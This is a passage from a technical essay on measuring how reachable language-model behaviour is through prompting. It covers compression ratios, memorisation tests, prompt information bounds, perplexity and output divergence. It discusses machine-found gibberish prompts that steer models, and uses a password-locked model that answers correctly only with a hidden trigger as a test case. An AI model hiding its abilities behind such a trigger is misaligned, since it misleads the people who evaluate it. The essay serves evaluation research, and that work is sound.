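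This helps to explain why Bhargava and colleagues found models highly controllable while Cheng and colleagues call control "surprisingly fragile". Bhargava's team used a known target to guide the search for a single working prompt, which could be any string of tokens. Cheng's team sent requests in plain English and counted the outputs. Suppose that only one ten-token string makes a model write a certain word. For Bhargava and colleagues, the word is reachable. But ten-token strings drawn at random from Falcon's vocabulary would include the right one about once in 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ attempts, so in GenCtrl the word would be unreachable for any p a tester could use.

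Failures also affect the two measures differently. Bhargava's figures are averages over pairs of texts and targets, so a single failure barely changes them. In GenCtrl, a single failure among 61 starting texts disqualifies the outcome. If a model reaches an outcome from each starting text with a probability of 97 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that it reaches the outcome from all 61 is 0.97⁶¹, or about 16 per cent. A model could therefore do very well on Bhargava's measure and badly on GenCtrl's.

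One of the six test cases is a model that adds correctly only after a ten-token machine-found string. The two methods would give opposite results for this model. With k = 10, the right sum is in its reachable set. In a GenCtrl test with p = 0.01 and inputs drawn from ordinary users' questions, the right sum would count as unreachable unless at least one question in a hundred contained the string.

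## Prompt length and the information a prompt supplies

Counting tokens is the simplest way to measure how hard a prompt is to reach. Minimal prompt length is the number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes a model succeed. For a particular text, success means that the model produces it exactly under greedy decoding. For a task, such as adding two-digit numbers, success means that the model solves nearly every problem with the same prompt, and only the tokens that stay the same from problem to problem count towards the length.

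A prompt's length is a poor guide to how easily people come across it. A ten-token string of gibberish is shorter than many ordinary questions, but almost nobody would type it. Length is a better guide to how much a prompt can tell the model, since a short prompt can contain little helpful information.

### The shortest program that prints a text

The idea of minimal prompt length comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proposed independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the text and then stops. A million zeros have a low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

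Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that switching languages changes it by at most a constant. If a Java program prints a text, a Python program can print it too by including the Java program and a translator for Java, which adds the same length whatever the text. This constant hardly matters for a long text, but it can be larger than the complexity of a short one. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the extreme case of a language with a built-in command for the object being measured, which makes the object's complexity trivially small.

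We can treat a language model as a programming language and prompts as its programs. A model that has memorised a poem is then like a language with a built-in command for printing it, and a few tokens may be enough to trigger that command. For a task, the closer parallel is conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that takes one text as input and prints another. A uniform prompt for addition acts as such a program when the model turns "23 + 34" into "57".

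No method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every text. Running every possible program, shortest first, doesn't work because some programs never stop and there is no general way to tell which. Someone who finds a 500-bit program for a text knows only that its complexity is at most 500 bits, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) warns that such upper bounds may be arbitrarily loose. Minimal prompt length avoids the problem of programs that never stop, because a tester can halt the model as soon as its output departs from the target. But there are far too many prompts to try them all, so testers still get only an upper bound, the length of the shortest prompt they have found.

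### The adversarial compression ratio

Researchers first used minimal prompt length to study memorisation, the storing of training texts inside a model, which matters in disputes over copyright and privacy. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) reviews the usual definitions. A text is discoverably memorised if the model produces the rest of it when given the opening. It is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it.

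Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, thought that both definitions had serious flaws. A company could defeat the test for discoverable memorisation by instructing its model not to quote certain works, even though the model still stored them. The definition of extractable memorisation has the opposite problem, since a prompt that contains the whole text and asks the model to repeat it would count. Their alternative is the adversarial compression ratio (ACR):

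ACR = number of tokens in the target text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it.

They count a training text as memorised if its ratio is above their threshold of 1, which means the prompt is shorter than the text. If a 14-token prompt produces a 17-token sentence, the ratio is about 1.21.

Their search program, MiniPrompt, starts with five random tokens and swaps them for better ones over up to 200 steps. If it finds a prompt that works, it starts again with one token fewer. If it fails, it tries again with five more tokens and more steps. Since the program may miss shorter prompts, the ratio it reports is a lower bound on the true one.

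Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. For the version with 1.4 billion parameters, the program found prompts shorter than the target for almost half of a set of famous quotations. It also found them for some Wikipedia sentences from the training data, but for none of the sampled Associated Press sentences, which were published after the models were trained. Larger Pythia models compressed more of the quotations. The team also tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The program could compress nearly as much Harry Potter text with this version as with the model before that training, so the forgetting seemed superficial.

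Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens and could not compress any of them. They took this as reassurance that the method does not give false positives, but the counting limit on short prompts makes this result almost certain for any model. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the chance of compressing even one of the 100 strings is below about 0.3 per cent. The news sentences are a more informative check, because ordinary English is far more predictable than random tokens.

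One exception they set aside matters more for abilities. A prompt such as "count from 1 to 1000" has a very high ratio, although the model need not have memorised any particular text. The ratio therefore can't separate recalling from computing. This may be acceptable for a claim about ability, since the model had to supply the numbers either way.

### A sentence from after the training cutoff

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, repeated the procedure with Llama 2 13B on two sentences: the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's common quotation "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", and a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. They found a 14-token prompt for the 17 tokens of the Gretzky line and a 22-token prompt for Brunson's 23 tokens. Both ratios of sentence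 length to prompt length are above 1, so the procedure would count the model as having memorised a sentence it could not have seen.

The prompt for Brunson's remark includes many of his own words, among them "allowed", "worst", "think" and "possible scenario". The search does not prevent this. Even the example in the original ACR paper, a four-token prompt for the line "To be or not to be, that is the question", contains the letters "TOBE". Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each target token it reuses, but they have not tested this. With a one-token penalty, two reused tokens would lower Brunson's ratio to 23/24.

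The demonstration is less decisive than it sounds, because Cooper and colleagues relaxed the criterion for success. They had found that many prompts the original code marked as successful did not produce the target when the model ran. So they required the geometric mean of the target's token probabilities to be at least 0.9, instead of requiring exact reproduction under greedy decoding. Over 23 tokens, that guarantees only a roughly 9 per cent chance (0.9²³) of sampling the whole sentence. Brunson's ratio of 1.05 is also barely over the threshold. Still, one post-cutoff success shows that passing the relaxed test does not prove memorisation.

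### Comparing with matched controls

As a remedy, Cooper and colleagues propose applying exactly the same treatment and scoring to matched controls, which are texts the model cannot have memorised. The controls should come from the same kind of source as the texts suspected of being memorised and have the same length and format. For example, the controls for Wikipedia passages in the training data can be passages from entries written after the cutoff.

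The comparison, which they call a conformal test, has five steps:

1. Fix the whole procedure in advance, including the model, the way of choosing prompts and the scoring rule. A typical score is the probability that the model continues a passage's opening with the exact words that follow.
2. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, α.
3. Collect N controls and score each one.
4. Score the suspected text s in the same way and calculate

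   p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

5. Claim that the model has memorised s only if p(s) is no greater than α.

Suppose there are 5,000 controls and four of them score at least as high as the suspected text. Then p = 5/5,001, or just under 0.1 per cent, and the text passes at α = 0.1 per cent. If five controls scored that high, it would fail.

The test works because, if s were another non-training text of the same kind, its score would come from the same source as the other N. It would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1, so its chance of being among the top five would be at most 5/5,001. Any claim at α = 0.1 per cent needs at least 999 controls, because p can never be lower than 1/(N + 1).

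The guarantee applies to one text at a time, so anyone who tests 5,000 non-training passages at this level should expect about five false alarms. The guarantee also depends on good controls, which can be hard to find. When Cooper and colleagues used a recent Suzanne Collins novel as the control for *The Hunger Games*, they had to remove its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very likely seen. A text that fails the test may still be in the model, since another prompt might bring it out.

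The test needs no special rule to exclude prompts that ask a model to repeat a text. When asked to do this, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, exactly copied 70.1 per cent of 3,000 training passages and 70.6 per cent of 3,000 passages from after the training cutoff. Its high score on the training passages is therefore not evidence of memorization.

A more realistic experiment used the base version of the same model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Cooper and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 control passages from after the training cutoff, then checked whether it wrote the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54 per cent of the training passages, and the controls gave a false-alarm rate of 1.84 per cent. About 24 per cent of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54) were therefore false positives,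 but the result doesn't show which ones.

With 50-token continuations the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the one control behind the 0.04 was text the model had already seen. This supports the usual practice, which Satvaty and colleagues describe, of testing memorisation with 50-token continuations. It also suggests caution in tests of ability, whose answers are often a single token.

### Memorised text that nobody could extract

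A text can pass the test and still be practically impossible to get out of the model. If the model generates it with probability 10⁻²¹ on each attempt, you would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Such low probabilities can still be strong evidence of memorisation, because comparable new text may be even less probable. Cooper and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to compare Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with his 2025 novel. About 68.5 per cent of the older book lay in passages that the model gave a higher probability than any passage in the newer one, a threshold of only 10⁻²¹. But only 12.3 per cent lay in passages that someone would have a 95 per cent chance of producing exactly within 100,000 attempts.

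They therefore define text as extractably memorised if it beats its matched controls and a fixed procedure produces it with near certainty within a realistic number of queries. Claims about ability need the same separation between evidence that the model supplied the answers and evidence that anyone is likely to obtain them.

### How many answers fit in a prompt

As a matched control for an ability, an evaluator could run the same prompt search on the same questions with random answers in place of the correct ones. If the search does just as well on the random answers, its success on the correct ones is no evidence of ability. Bhargava and colleagues' experiments provide a rough control of this kind for single tokens, since prompts of up to ten tokens made Falcon-7b produce nearly half of the random target tokens tested.

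One can estimate in advance how much information a prompt could supply for a whole test. Choosing one item from N equally likely ones conveys log₂ N bits, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain. With a vocabulary of 65,536 = 2¹⁶ tokens, each token carries at most 16 bits and a ten-token prompt at most 160. An answer key to 100 questions with four options each has 4¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ possible versions, so if all are equally likely it holds 200 bits, more than a ten-token prompt can carry.

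Suppose someone puts the same ten tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2¹⁶, before each of 100 four-option questions. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces one fixed set of answers, so the 2¹⁶⁰ possible prompts produce at most 2¹⁶⁰ sets. If the answer key is random, the chance that any of these sets matches it completely is at most 2¹⁶⁰/2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. A perfect score with a ten-token prompt therefore almost certainly can't be explained by the prompt alone.

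Ten tokens can supply more than 80 of the 100 answers, because many different answer sheets get most of the questions right and the prompt doesn't have to specify which ones come out wrong. If every prompt led to an unrelated sheet of guesses, the best of the 2¹⁶⁰ sheets would probably match a random key on 93 or 94 questions, and the chance of any sheet matching 95 or more would be below 2 per cent. This is a worst case, since somebody would have to find the best prompt among all 2¹⁶⁰, but it shows that a ten-token prompt could in principle account for a score of 90 on a 100-question test.

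### Choosing the best of many prompts

Choosing among prompts can also add information about the answers. Someone who writes 1,024 prompts, tries them all and keeps the one with the highest score has used the answers to pick one of 2¹⁰ prompts. This adds at most 10 bits, however long the prompts are, and it can add information even if no prompt mentions any of the answers. If a model that merely guesses has a chance q of reaching some score with one prompt, the chance that at least one of the 1,024 prompts reaches it is at most 1,024q.

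Choosing one of 1,024 prompts supplies ten bits, enough to spell out five answers on a four-option test. Picking the prompt with the best score can raise the result by more than five answers, though. On a 100-question test, a guesser gets 25 right on average and has about a 0.07 per cent chance of getting 40 or more. If the 1,024 prompts lead to independent guesses, the chance that at least one reaches 40 is about a half. An evaluator who reports only the best score may then credit the prompt with 15 extra correct answers that came from luck.

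The limit of 10 bits assumes that the list of prompts was complete before scoring began. A search program usually builds each round of candidates from the best prompts in the previous round. Ten rounds of picking the best of 1,024 could supply up to 100 bits, and using the model's gradients could add more. A ten-token string still can't carry more than 160 bits, however long the search runs.

The usual remedy is to test the chosen prompt on held-out questions, whose answers were not used to write or select it. On 100 new questions, a guesser again has only a 0.07 per cent chance of reaching 40, no matter how many prompts the evaluator tried earlier. If the evaluator then revises the prompt and tests it on the same held-out questions, those questions begin to lose their value, because their answers now affect which prompt is chosen.

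Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, build a similar check into a count of bits for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples). They add up the bits needed to encode each training answer just before the model learns from it, then subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new answers. If the answers are random choices among four options, training on them teaches the model nothing that helps with new questions. Each answer takes about 2 bits both before and after training, so the difference is close to zero.

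They hope to use this quantity to distinguish eliciting an ability that a model already has, which should take little information, from teaching it a new one. Their paper develops the idea with theorems and toy models of fine-tuning, and applying it to prompts would be a further step. Held-out questions expose a prompt that lists answers, but they don't expose one that teaches a general method, because that prompt will work on new questions as well as old ones.

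### Bits carried and bits gained

A prompt's length limits how much information it carries, but its effect on the output can be much larger. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, measures the effect by comparing the probability of an output z with and without the prompt p:

value = log₂ [ P(z given p) / P(z without p) ].

If a prompt raises the probability of an answer from 1/1,024 to 1/2, its value is 9 bits. This version applies to models that answer immediately; Pass's full measure also penalizes the time a model spends reasoning. Pass notes that a long prompt can be useless or even harmful, while a single trigger token may raise the log-probability of a long output by hundreds of bits.

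A high value does not show where the information came from. In Pass's example, the target is a random string and the prompt supplies it for the model to copy. The prompt has a very high value, although the model contributes almost nothing.

Comparing the two quantities helps to separate these cases. Suppose the target were drawn at random from the model's own outputs without a prompt. For any one prompt, the ratio inside the logarithm averages at most 1 over such outputs, so the chance that it reaches 2ᵇ is at most 2⁻ᵇ. With 2¹⁶ possible one-token prompts, the chance that any of them has a value of b bits or more is at most 2¹⁶⁻ᵇ. For a value of 300 bits, that chance is at most 2⁻²⁸⁴, so if a single token has such a value, the model must already have contained the link between the token and the output. A prompt that supplies a string of 100 random tokens can also have a high value, up to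 about 1,600 bits, but the prompt itself carries about that much information.

### The string, the dictated answer and the manual

These measures give different verdicts on three of the six test prompts for adding two-digit numbers.

The machine-found string has ten fixed tokens and carries at most 160 bits. If each answer could be any of the 179 possible sums, a list of the answers to all 8,100 problems would take 8,100 × log₂ 179, or about 60,600 bits. If the answers were random, even the best ten-token string would almost certainly match fewer than 200 of them. A string that gets nearly all 8,100 problems right therefore cannot be supplying the answers itself.

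A short prompt could still specify which rule the model should follow, because a rule can be much shorter than the list of answers it generates. But a short instruction works only if the model already has the operations it calls for. In Python, "a + b" is short because addition is built into the language. Without built-in addition, a programmer would have to write out the carrying digit by digit. A very short working prompt is therefore good evidence that most of the method is in the model, but its length is little help in judging whether anyone would find it.

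"Whatever I ask, output 57" is the shortest of the three prompts, at seven or eight tokens. Judged by length alone, it would look like the best evidence that the model can add, although whoever writes the prompt does all the adding. Counting information avoids this mistake if the count covers the whole task. The user has to choose one of 179 numbers for each problem, which can take up to 7.5 bits, or 60,600 bits for 8,100 problems, as much as the full list of answers. The prompt also fails under the adversarial compression ratio, because it is longer than the one- or two-token answer. But the plain question "What is 23 + 34?" would fail for the same reason, even when the model answers it correctly. The ratio was designed for long texts and is of little use for short answers.

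The expert manual is by far the longest prompt. Its 5,000 tokens could carry up to 80,000 bits, enough to hold every sum. Reading the manual would rule out such a list, but the token count alone can't. The manual's length is also only an upper bound on what the model needs. An evaluator could delete the manual section by section and test the model after each cut, much as MiniPrompt shortens its strings. If one sentence about carrying were enough, the other pages would be irrelevant to whether the model can add. If the model failed whenever any step was missing, the manual would probably be supplying much of the method. Either way, a teacher could find or write such a manual more easily than the ten-token string, so ranking the two by length reverses their order of reachability.

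### How the tokenizer changes the count

All these lengths depend on the tokenizer. Ignoring spaces, each worked example in the test prompts, such as "41 + 25 = 66.", takes six tokens if every number is one token, and nine if the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, as some do. The same three examples therefore take 18 tokens for one model and 27 for another.

The compression ratio changes too. In the "To be or not to be" illustration, the target has 12 tokens and the prompt has 4, giving a ratio of 3. The target has 41 characters and the prompt, "urgesTOBE quote!", has 16, so the ratio in characters is about 2.6. A text whose ratio is close to 1 could pass the threshold with one tokenizer and fail with another.

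A prompt's length depends on the tokenizer, even when measured in bits instead of tokens. With a vocabulary of 65,536, four tokens carry at most 64 bits. If a tokenizer used single characters from a set of 256, the same prompt would be 16 tokens of 8 bits each, or 128 bits. A developer could also add the password to the vocabulary as a single token, which would reduce its length to one without making it easier to guess. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which uses a model's probabilities to measure the information in a text, treats the tokenizer and formatting rules as part of a fixed public protocol. Prompt lengths need the same treatment, particularly when comparing models.

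## Perplexity and distance from natural phrasing

A token count treats a common word and a stray fragment of code alike. Perplexity takes account of which tokens a prompt contains, by measuring how badly a language model predicts them. Suppose a text has n tokens, and the model gives each one some probability after reading those before it. Multiplying the n probabilities gives P, the probability of the whole text, and

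perplexity = P^(−1/n).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The base-2 logarithm of the perplexity is the average surprise per token in bits. Multiplying that by the number of tokens, n, gives the total surprise, −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the whole text.

The table compares a string of gibberish with an ordinary paragraph.

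| | Gibberish string | Ordinary paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 100 |
| Perplexity | 10,000 | 10 |
| Surprise per token | 13.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Total surprise | 133 bits | 332 bits |
| Probability of the exact text | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The paragraph reads naturally, and its perplexity is a thousand times lower than the string's. Yet the model is 10⁶⁰ times more likely to write the string than that exact paragraph, because the paragraph has many more tokens, each of which could have been different.

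Perplexity also differs from naturalness. A page that repeats one word has low perplexity because it soon becomes easy to predict, but nobody writes like that. A short sentence about an obscure island may have a perplexity in the hundreds and be perfectly good English. Averaging over tokens can also hide gibberish. If 90 tokens of a 100-token prompt have a perplexity of 10 and the other 10 have a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 20.

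### Nonsense that works

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared human and machine-made prompts on simple factual tasks, such as naming the continent where a place lies. The human prompts were templates like "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". For each task, a program searched for five-token templates that produced the most right answers on training examples. With OPT-350m, a small language model, the machine-made templates produced the right answer 43.4 per cent of the time on average, and the human ones 29.5 per cent. The machine-made templates had an average perplexity of 40,900, compared with 600 for the human ones. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in OPT's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,265, so the machine-made templates were not far from random text.

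One template for a larger version of the model put "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the place name and beat sensible human wordings. The template includes one of the possible answers, so part of its advantage may come from pushing the model towards a common answer.

Nonsense can also consist of ordinary words. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained a small model on children's stories, with whole words as its tokens. They searched for a prompt with nearly the same effect as "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" and found one that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas". Machine-found prompts relied more than ordinary prompts on tokens that were rare in the training data. A simple classifier could also use the model's internal activity to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, even though they led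 to similar outputs.

Search programs may produce gibberish simply because nobody asks them for anything else. That is the argument of Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*. The usual search looks for the prompt that makes the answer most probable and ignores how probable the prompt is. They propose minimising the sum of the two surprises:

−log₂ P(answer given prompt) − log₂ P(prompt).

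A 133-bit string that makes the answer almost certain scores 133. A 40-bit question that gets the answer half the time scores 41, which is much better.

They tested the idea on 371 trivia questions with a version of Llama-3.2-1B, giving the search only the answers. One target was "Roger Federer", and the original question asked who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles. Their method found "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", which still led to Federer. A language model judge preferred their prompts to those of three other methods in 329 cases, although the judge's instructions named the methods. The readable prompts made the answers slightly less probable than the original questions did, and some failed to produce the answer. Even so, a gibberish string from a search program is poor evidence that only gibberish works, because the string's perplexity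 is only an upper bound on how strange a prompt has to be.

### Three distances from an ordinary phrasing

Another approach is to measure how far the eliciting prompt is from an ordinary phrasing, such as "What is 23 + 34?"

**Edit distance** is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one prompt into another. Two prompts are close if they share most of their tokens in the same order, regardless of meaning. "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is 23 − 34?" are one edit apart, but "Add twenty-three to thirty-four" shares almost no tokens with either, even though it means the same as the first.

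The effect of a single edit varies widely. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 machine-found prompts of ten tokens, each of which made the model Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation. They could delete at least one token from 73.2 per cent of the prompts without changing the output. They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. On average, about 303 of the replacements left the output unchanged, but for half the tokens the number was 15 or fewer. Almost any change to the last token ruined the output.

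**Embedding distance** is meant to compare the meanings of texts. A model converts each text into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Texts on the same subject tend to be close, even if they ask for different things.

Embedding distance works fairly well for comparing human-written prompts with each other, but badly for comparing them with machine-made prompts, where it would be most useful. Kervadec and colleagues checked whether pairs of templates with similar embeddings also gave the same answers. For OPT-350m, the correlation was 0.53 when people had written both templates, but only 0.11 when one was human-written and the other machine-made, with a confidence interval that included zero.

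Prompts can also work when their content is unrelated to the task. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for readable system prompts that avoided any vocabulary related to the problems. The prompts described things like tone, ritual or persona, but still told the model to answer the question. Their embeddings were about as far from the task descriptions as those of random unrelated texts. With Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models tested, the prompts averaged 73.2 per cent over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1 per cent for the best general-purpose prompt and 68.0 per cent for prompts that a program had optimised for each benchmark. With the three smaller models, they roughly matched the best alternative.

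**Output divergence** ignores the wording and compares what the model does. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compare an original prompt p* with another prompt p, they sample outputs d from the model's responses to p* and average

log P(d given p*) − log P(d given p).

The divergence is zero only if each output is equally likely under both prompts. It also depends on the direction. Suppose the model answers 57 with probability 0.9 and 58 with probability 0.1 when given p*, and gives each answer with probability 0.5 when given p. The divergence is then 0.53 bits from p* to p and 0.74 bits from p to p*.

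Melamed's team took 100 ordinary instructions and sampled 100 responses to each from Vicuna-7B, an open model. A search program looked for another prompt that made those responses as probable as possible. For "Describe the star formation process", it found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", at a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, given the same responses, produced "What leads to the creation of new stars?", at 16.3. By this measure, the garbled prompt is much closer to the original than the clear English question. The program found a closer prompt than GPT-4's for 92 of the 100 instructions when it started from GPT-4's prompt, but only about half the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

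The difference is smaller than it looks from the numbers, because the divergence is summed over the whole response. Over a response of 100 tokens, a divergence of 16.3 in natural logarithms means that each token is on average about 1.18 times less probable, which a reader might not notice.

Output divergence has a bigger problem as a measure of reachability because it depends on a prompt's effect, not on how hard the prompt is to find. An eliciting prompt succeeds where the plain question fails, so their outputs must differ, however easy the prompt was to write. Two prompts that both produce correct sums will have low divergence from each other even if a teacher wrote one and a program took a week to find the other. Output divergence can still help someone who has a garbled prompt find a readable one with the same effect.

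### Whether the prompts work on other models

A string that works on one model could depend on a quirk of that model. Melamed's team gave their 100 garbled prompts for Vicuna to other models and had GPT-4 score how well each response answered the original instruction. Responses got the top score 75 per cent of the time on Google's Gemini Pro, 62 per cent on GPT-4 and 36 per cent on Claude 3 Haiku. The figure for Vicuna-7B itself was 71 per cent, so the prompts lost little effectiveness on Gemini Pro and GPT-4. But these prompts started from GPT-4's readable suggestions, and many kept important words, such as "stars", so the other models may have been responding to those words.

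Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, included a control for this. They garbled short passages by searching for strings that two open models could translate back into the original, then asked other models ordinary questions about the passages. One set of passages described things that do not exist, so models could not answer from memory. The other contained 100 fairly easy arithmetic word problems. The control was the original passage with its words shuffled and symbols added, which was also the search's starting point.

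| Accuracy on five other models (average) | Original | Shuffled | Garbled by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Shuffled words alone were enough to answer about half the questions on invented facts. The search added roughly 27 percentage points on both sets, so the garbled strings must contain information beyond the keywords themselves, and models not used in the search could also use it. The garbled strings also lost a lot of information, particularly where the order of events matters. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.95 to 0.53 on the arithmetic problems.

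Optimised prompts that aim to improve a score often transfer less well. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that when system prompts were moved among 11 models, accuracy on a test of logical inference fell by an average of 1.4 per cent relative to each recipient's baseline. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), results depended on the pair of models. Four models improved significantly with prompts from others, and one prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49 to 17.59 per cent on chess puzzles. These results don't contradict those for the garbled twins, which only had to convey a request that the other model could already carry out.

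Batorski and colleagues conclude that their off-topic prompts transfer poorly too, but their figures are more mixed. On school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.5 per cent with a prompt found for the model OLMo-3-7B, against 38.7 per cent with the prompt found for Llama itself. The gap was much larger for Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 37.8 against 53.2 per cent. Transfer failed more clearly between tasks. OLMo's score on the arithmetic problems fell from 89.7 to 14.2 per cent when it was given the prompt found for medical questions.

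### Improbable to which model

A text's perplexity depends on the model used to measure it. In *The language of prompting* (2023), imperative prompts had an average perplexity of 12.94 under LLaMA 30b and 5.19 under OPT-IML 1.3b. Changing the mood, tense or modal verb moved LLaMA's figure by less than 0.1, so the choice of model mattered far more than these changes in wording.

Some of this variation comes from tokenizers. If a text has 60 bits of total surprise and one model splits it into ten tokens, its perplexity is 2⁶ = 64. If another model has the same total surprise but splits the text into twenty tokens, the perplexity is 2³ = 8. Total surprise is safer for comparing models, but it still depends on each model's training data. A model trained mainly on English web pages will assign low probability to a sentence in Faroese or a ward note full of medical abbreviations, even though people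 write such things every day. A perplexity cut-off would group such prompts with machine-found strings.

The model under test can also give a misleading measure of how natural a prompt is. If the developers of the password-locked model trained it to predict the prompts as well as the answers, the password would have appeared at the start of many training texts. The model might then assign the password a fairly high probability, while every other model would assign it a low one.

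### The worked examples, the string and the password

Of the six test prompts for two-digit addition, these three are the most useful for comparing the measures. The table gives rough figures for the text that each adds to the question. It includes two versions of the password. One is four words picked at random from a list of 2,000 common words, and the other is an ordinary six-token sentence about the weather.

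| Added text | Tokens | Perplexity | Total surprise | Edits from the plain question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 18 | 4.5 | 39 bits | 19 |
| Machine-found string | 10 | 10,000 | 133 bits | 10 |
| Password: four random words | 4 | 2,000 | 44 bits | 4 |
| Password: ordinary sentence | 6 | 10 | 20 bits | 6 |

The figures for the worked examples assume a reference model that assigns equal probability to all 90 two-digit numbers and predicts everything else, including the sums. If it could not add, each sum would take up to 7.5 more bits to encode, and the perplexity could rise to about 11. The perplexity of a few solved sums therefore depends on whether the reference model can do the task.

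Perplexity flags the machine-found string well and the random words reasonably well, but it misses the sentence, which reads like an ordinary remark about the weather. *Spurious Prompts* suggests that such cases can arise without a lock, since readable text unrelated to the task improved results in models that nobody had trained to respond to it.

Edit distance does worse, because it puts both passwords closest to the plain question and the worked examples furthest away. Embedding distance would probably place the worked examples near the question, because both are about adding. A password's embedding distance would depend on the subject of its code words, so "carry the one" would look closer than "copper window". Output divergence can't distinguish the three prompts when they all lead to the right sums.

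The weather sentence has a total surprise of 20 bits and the worked examples have 39, so the sentence wrongly looks easier to reach. This happens because total surprise scores one exact text. The 39 bits come entirely from the choice of six numbers, and there are about 531 billion ways to choose them. Presumably almost any choice would work as long as the sums are right, so a teacher can pick numbers without thinking. But only one exact weather sentence gets the model to add correctly, and a user who wrote a slightly different remark about the weather would still get wrong sums. To capture that difference, a measure has to add up the probabilities of all the prompts that work.

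## The probability that users would write the prompt

People who want the same thing from a model ask for it in different words. A measure of reachability can cover all these wordings by starting from a reference population, the group of users whose prompts define what counts as likely. Suppose each user in the group wants the model to do a certain task. Let D(p) be the probability that a user picked at random writes the prompt p, and let s(p) be the model's success rate on p. The population success probability is

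S = Σ D(p) × s(p),

where the sum runs over every possible prompt. S is the chance that a random user's first attempt succeeds. For example, suppose 60 per cent of users type "What is 23 + 34?", 30 per cent type "23+34" and 10 per cent type "add 23 and 34 please". If the model succeeds on these prompts 0, 100 and 50 per cent of the time, S is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. Under greedy decoding every s(p) is 0 or 1, so S is simply the total probability of the prompts that work.

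Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that work avoids the problem with total surprise, which scores only one exact text. Suppose one user in 200 puts three solved sums before an arithmetic question. If any correct sums work, these prompts add one in 200 to S, however unlikely each exact wording is. If the prompt instead needs a password that is an ordinary sentence about the weather, it adds only the probability that a user writes that exact sentence before an arithmetic question.

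A tester can estimate S without knowing D(p) for any single prompt, by drawing prompts at random from what users wrote. If 1,000 of these prompts lead to 350 successes, S is about 0.35, give or take three percentage points.

### One user's chances and everybody's

GenCtrl's sampling theorem rests on the fact that n independent attempts, each with a probability q of success, all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

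1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q = 0.01, it takes 299 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If q is one in a million and users send ten million queries, the expected number of successes is ten, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. Someone will almost certainly succeed, although a user who asks once still has a one-in-a-million chance.

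The expected number of successes approximates the probability of at least one success only when it is much smaller than 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It multiplies the number of queries, n, by the chance per query, q, and gives the result, nq = 1, as the chance of at least one harmful answer. But nq is the average number of harmful answers per day, and the probability of at least one is about 63 per cent.

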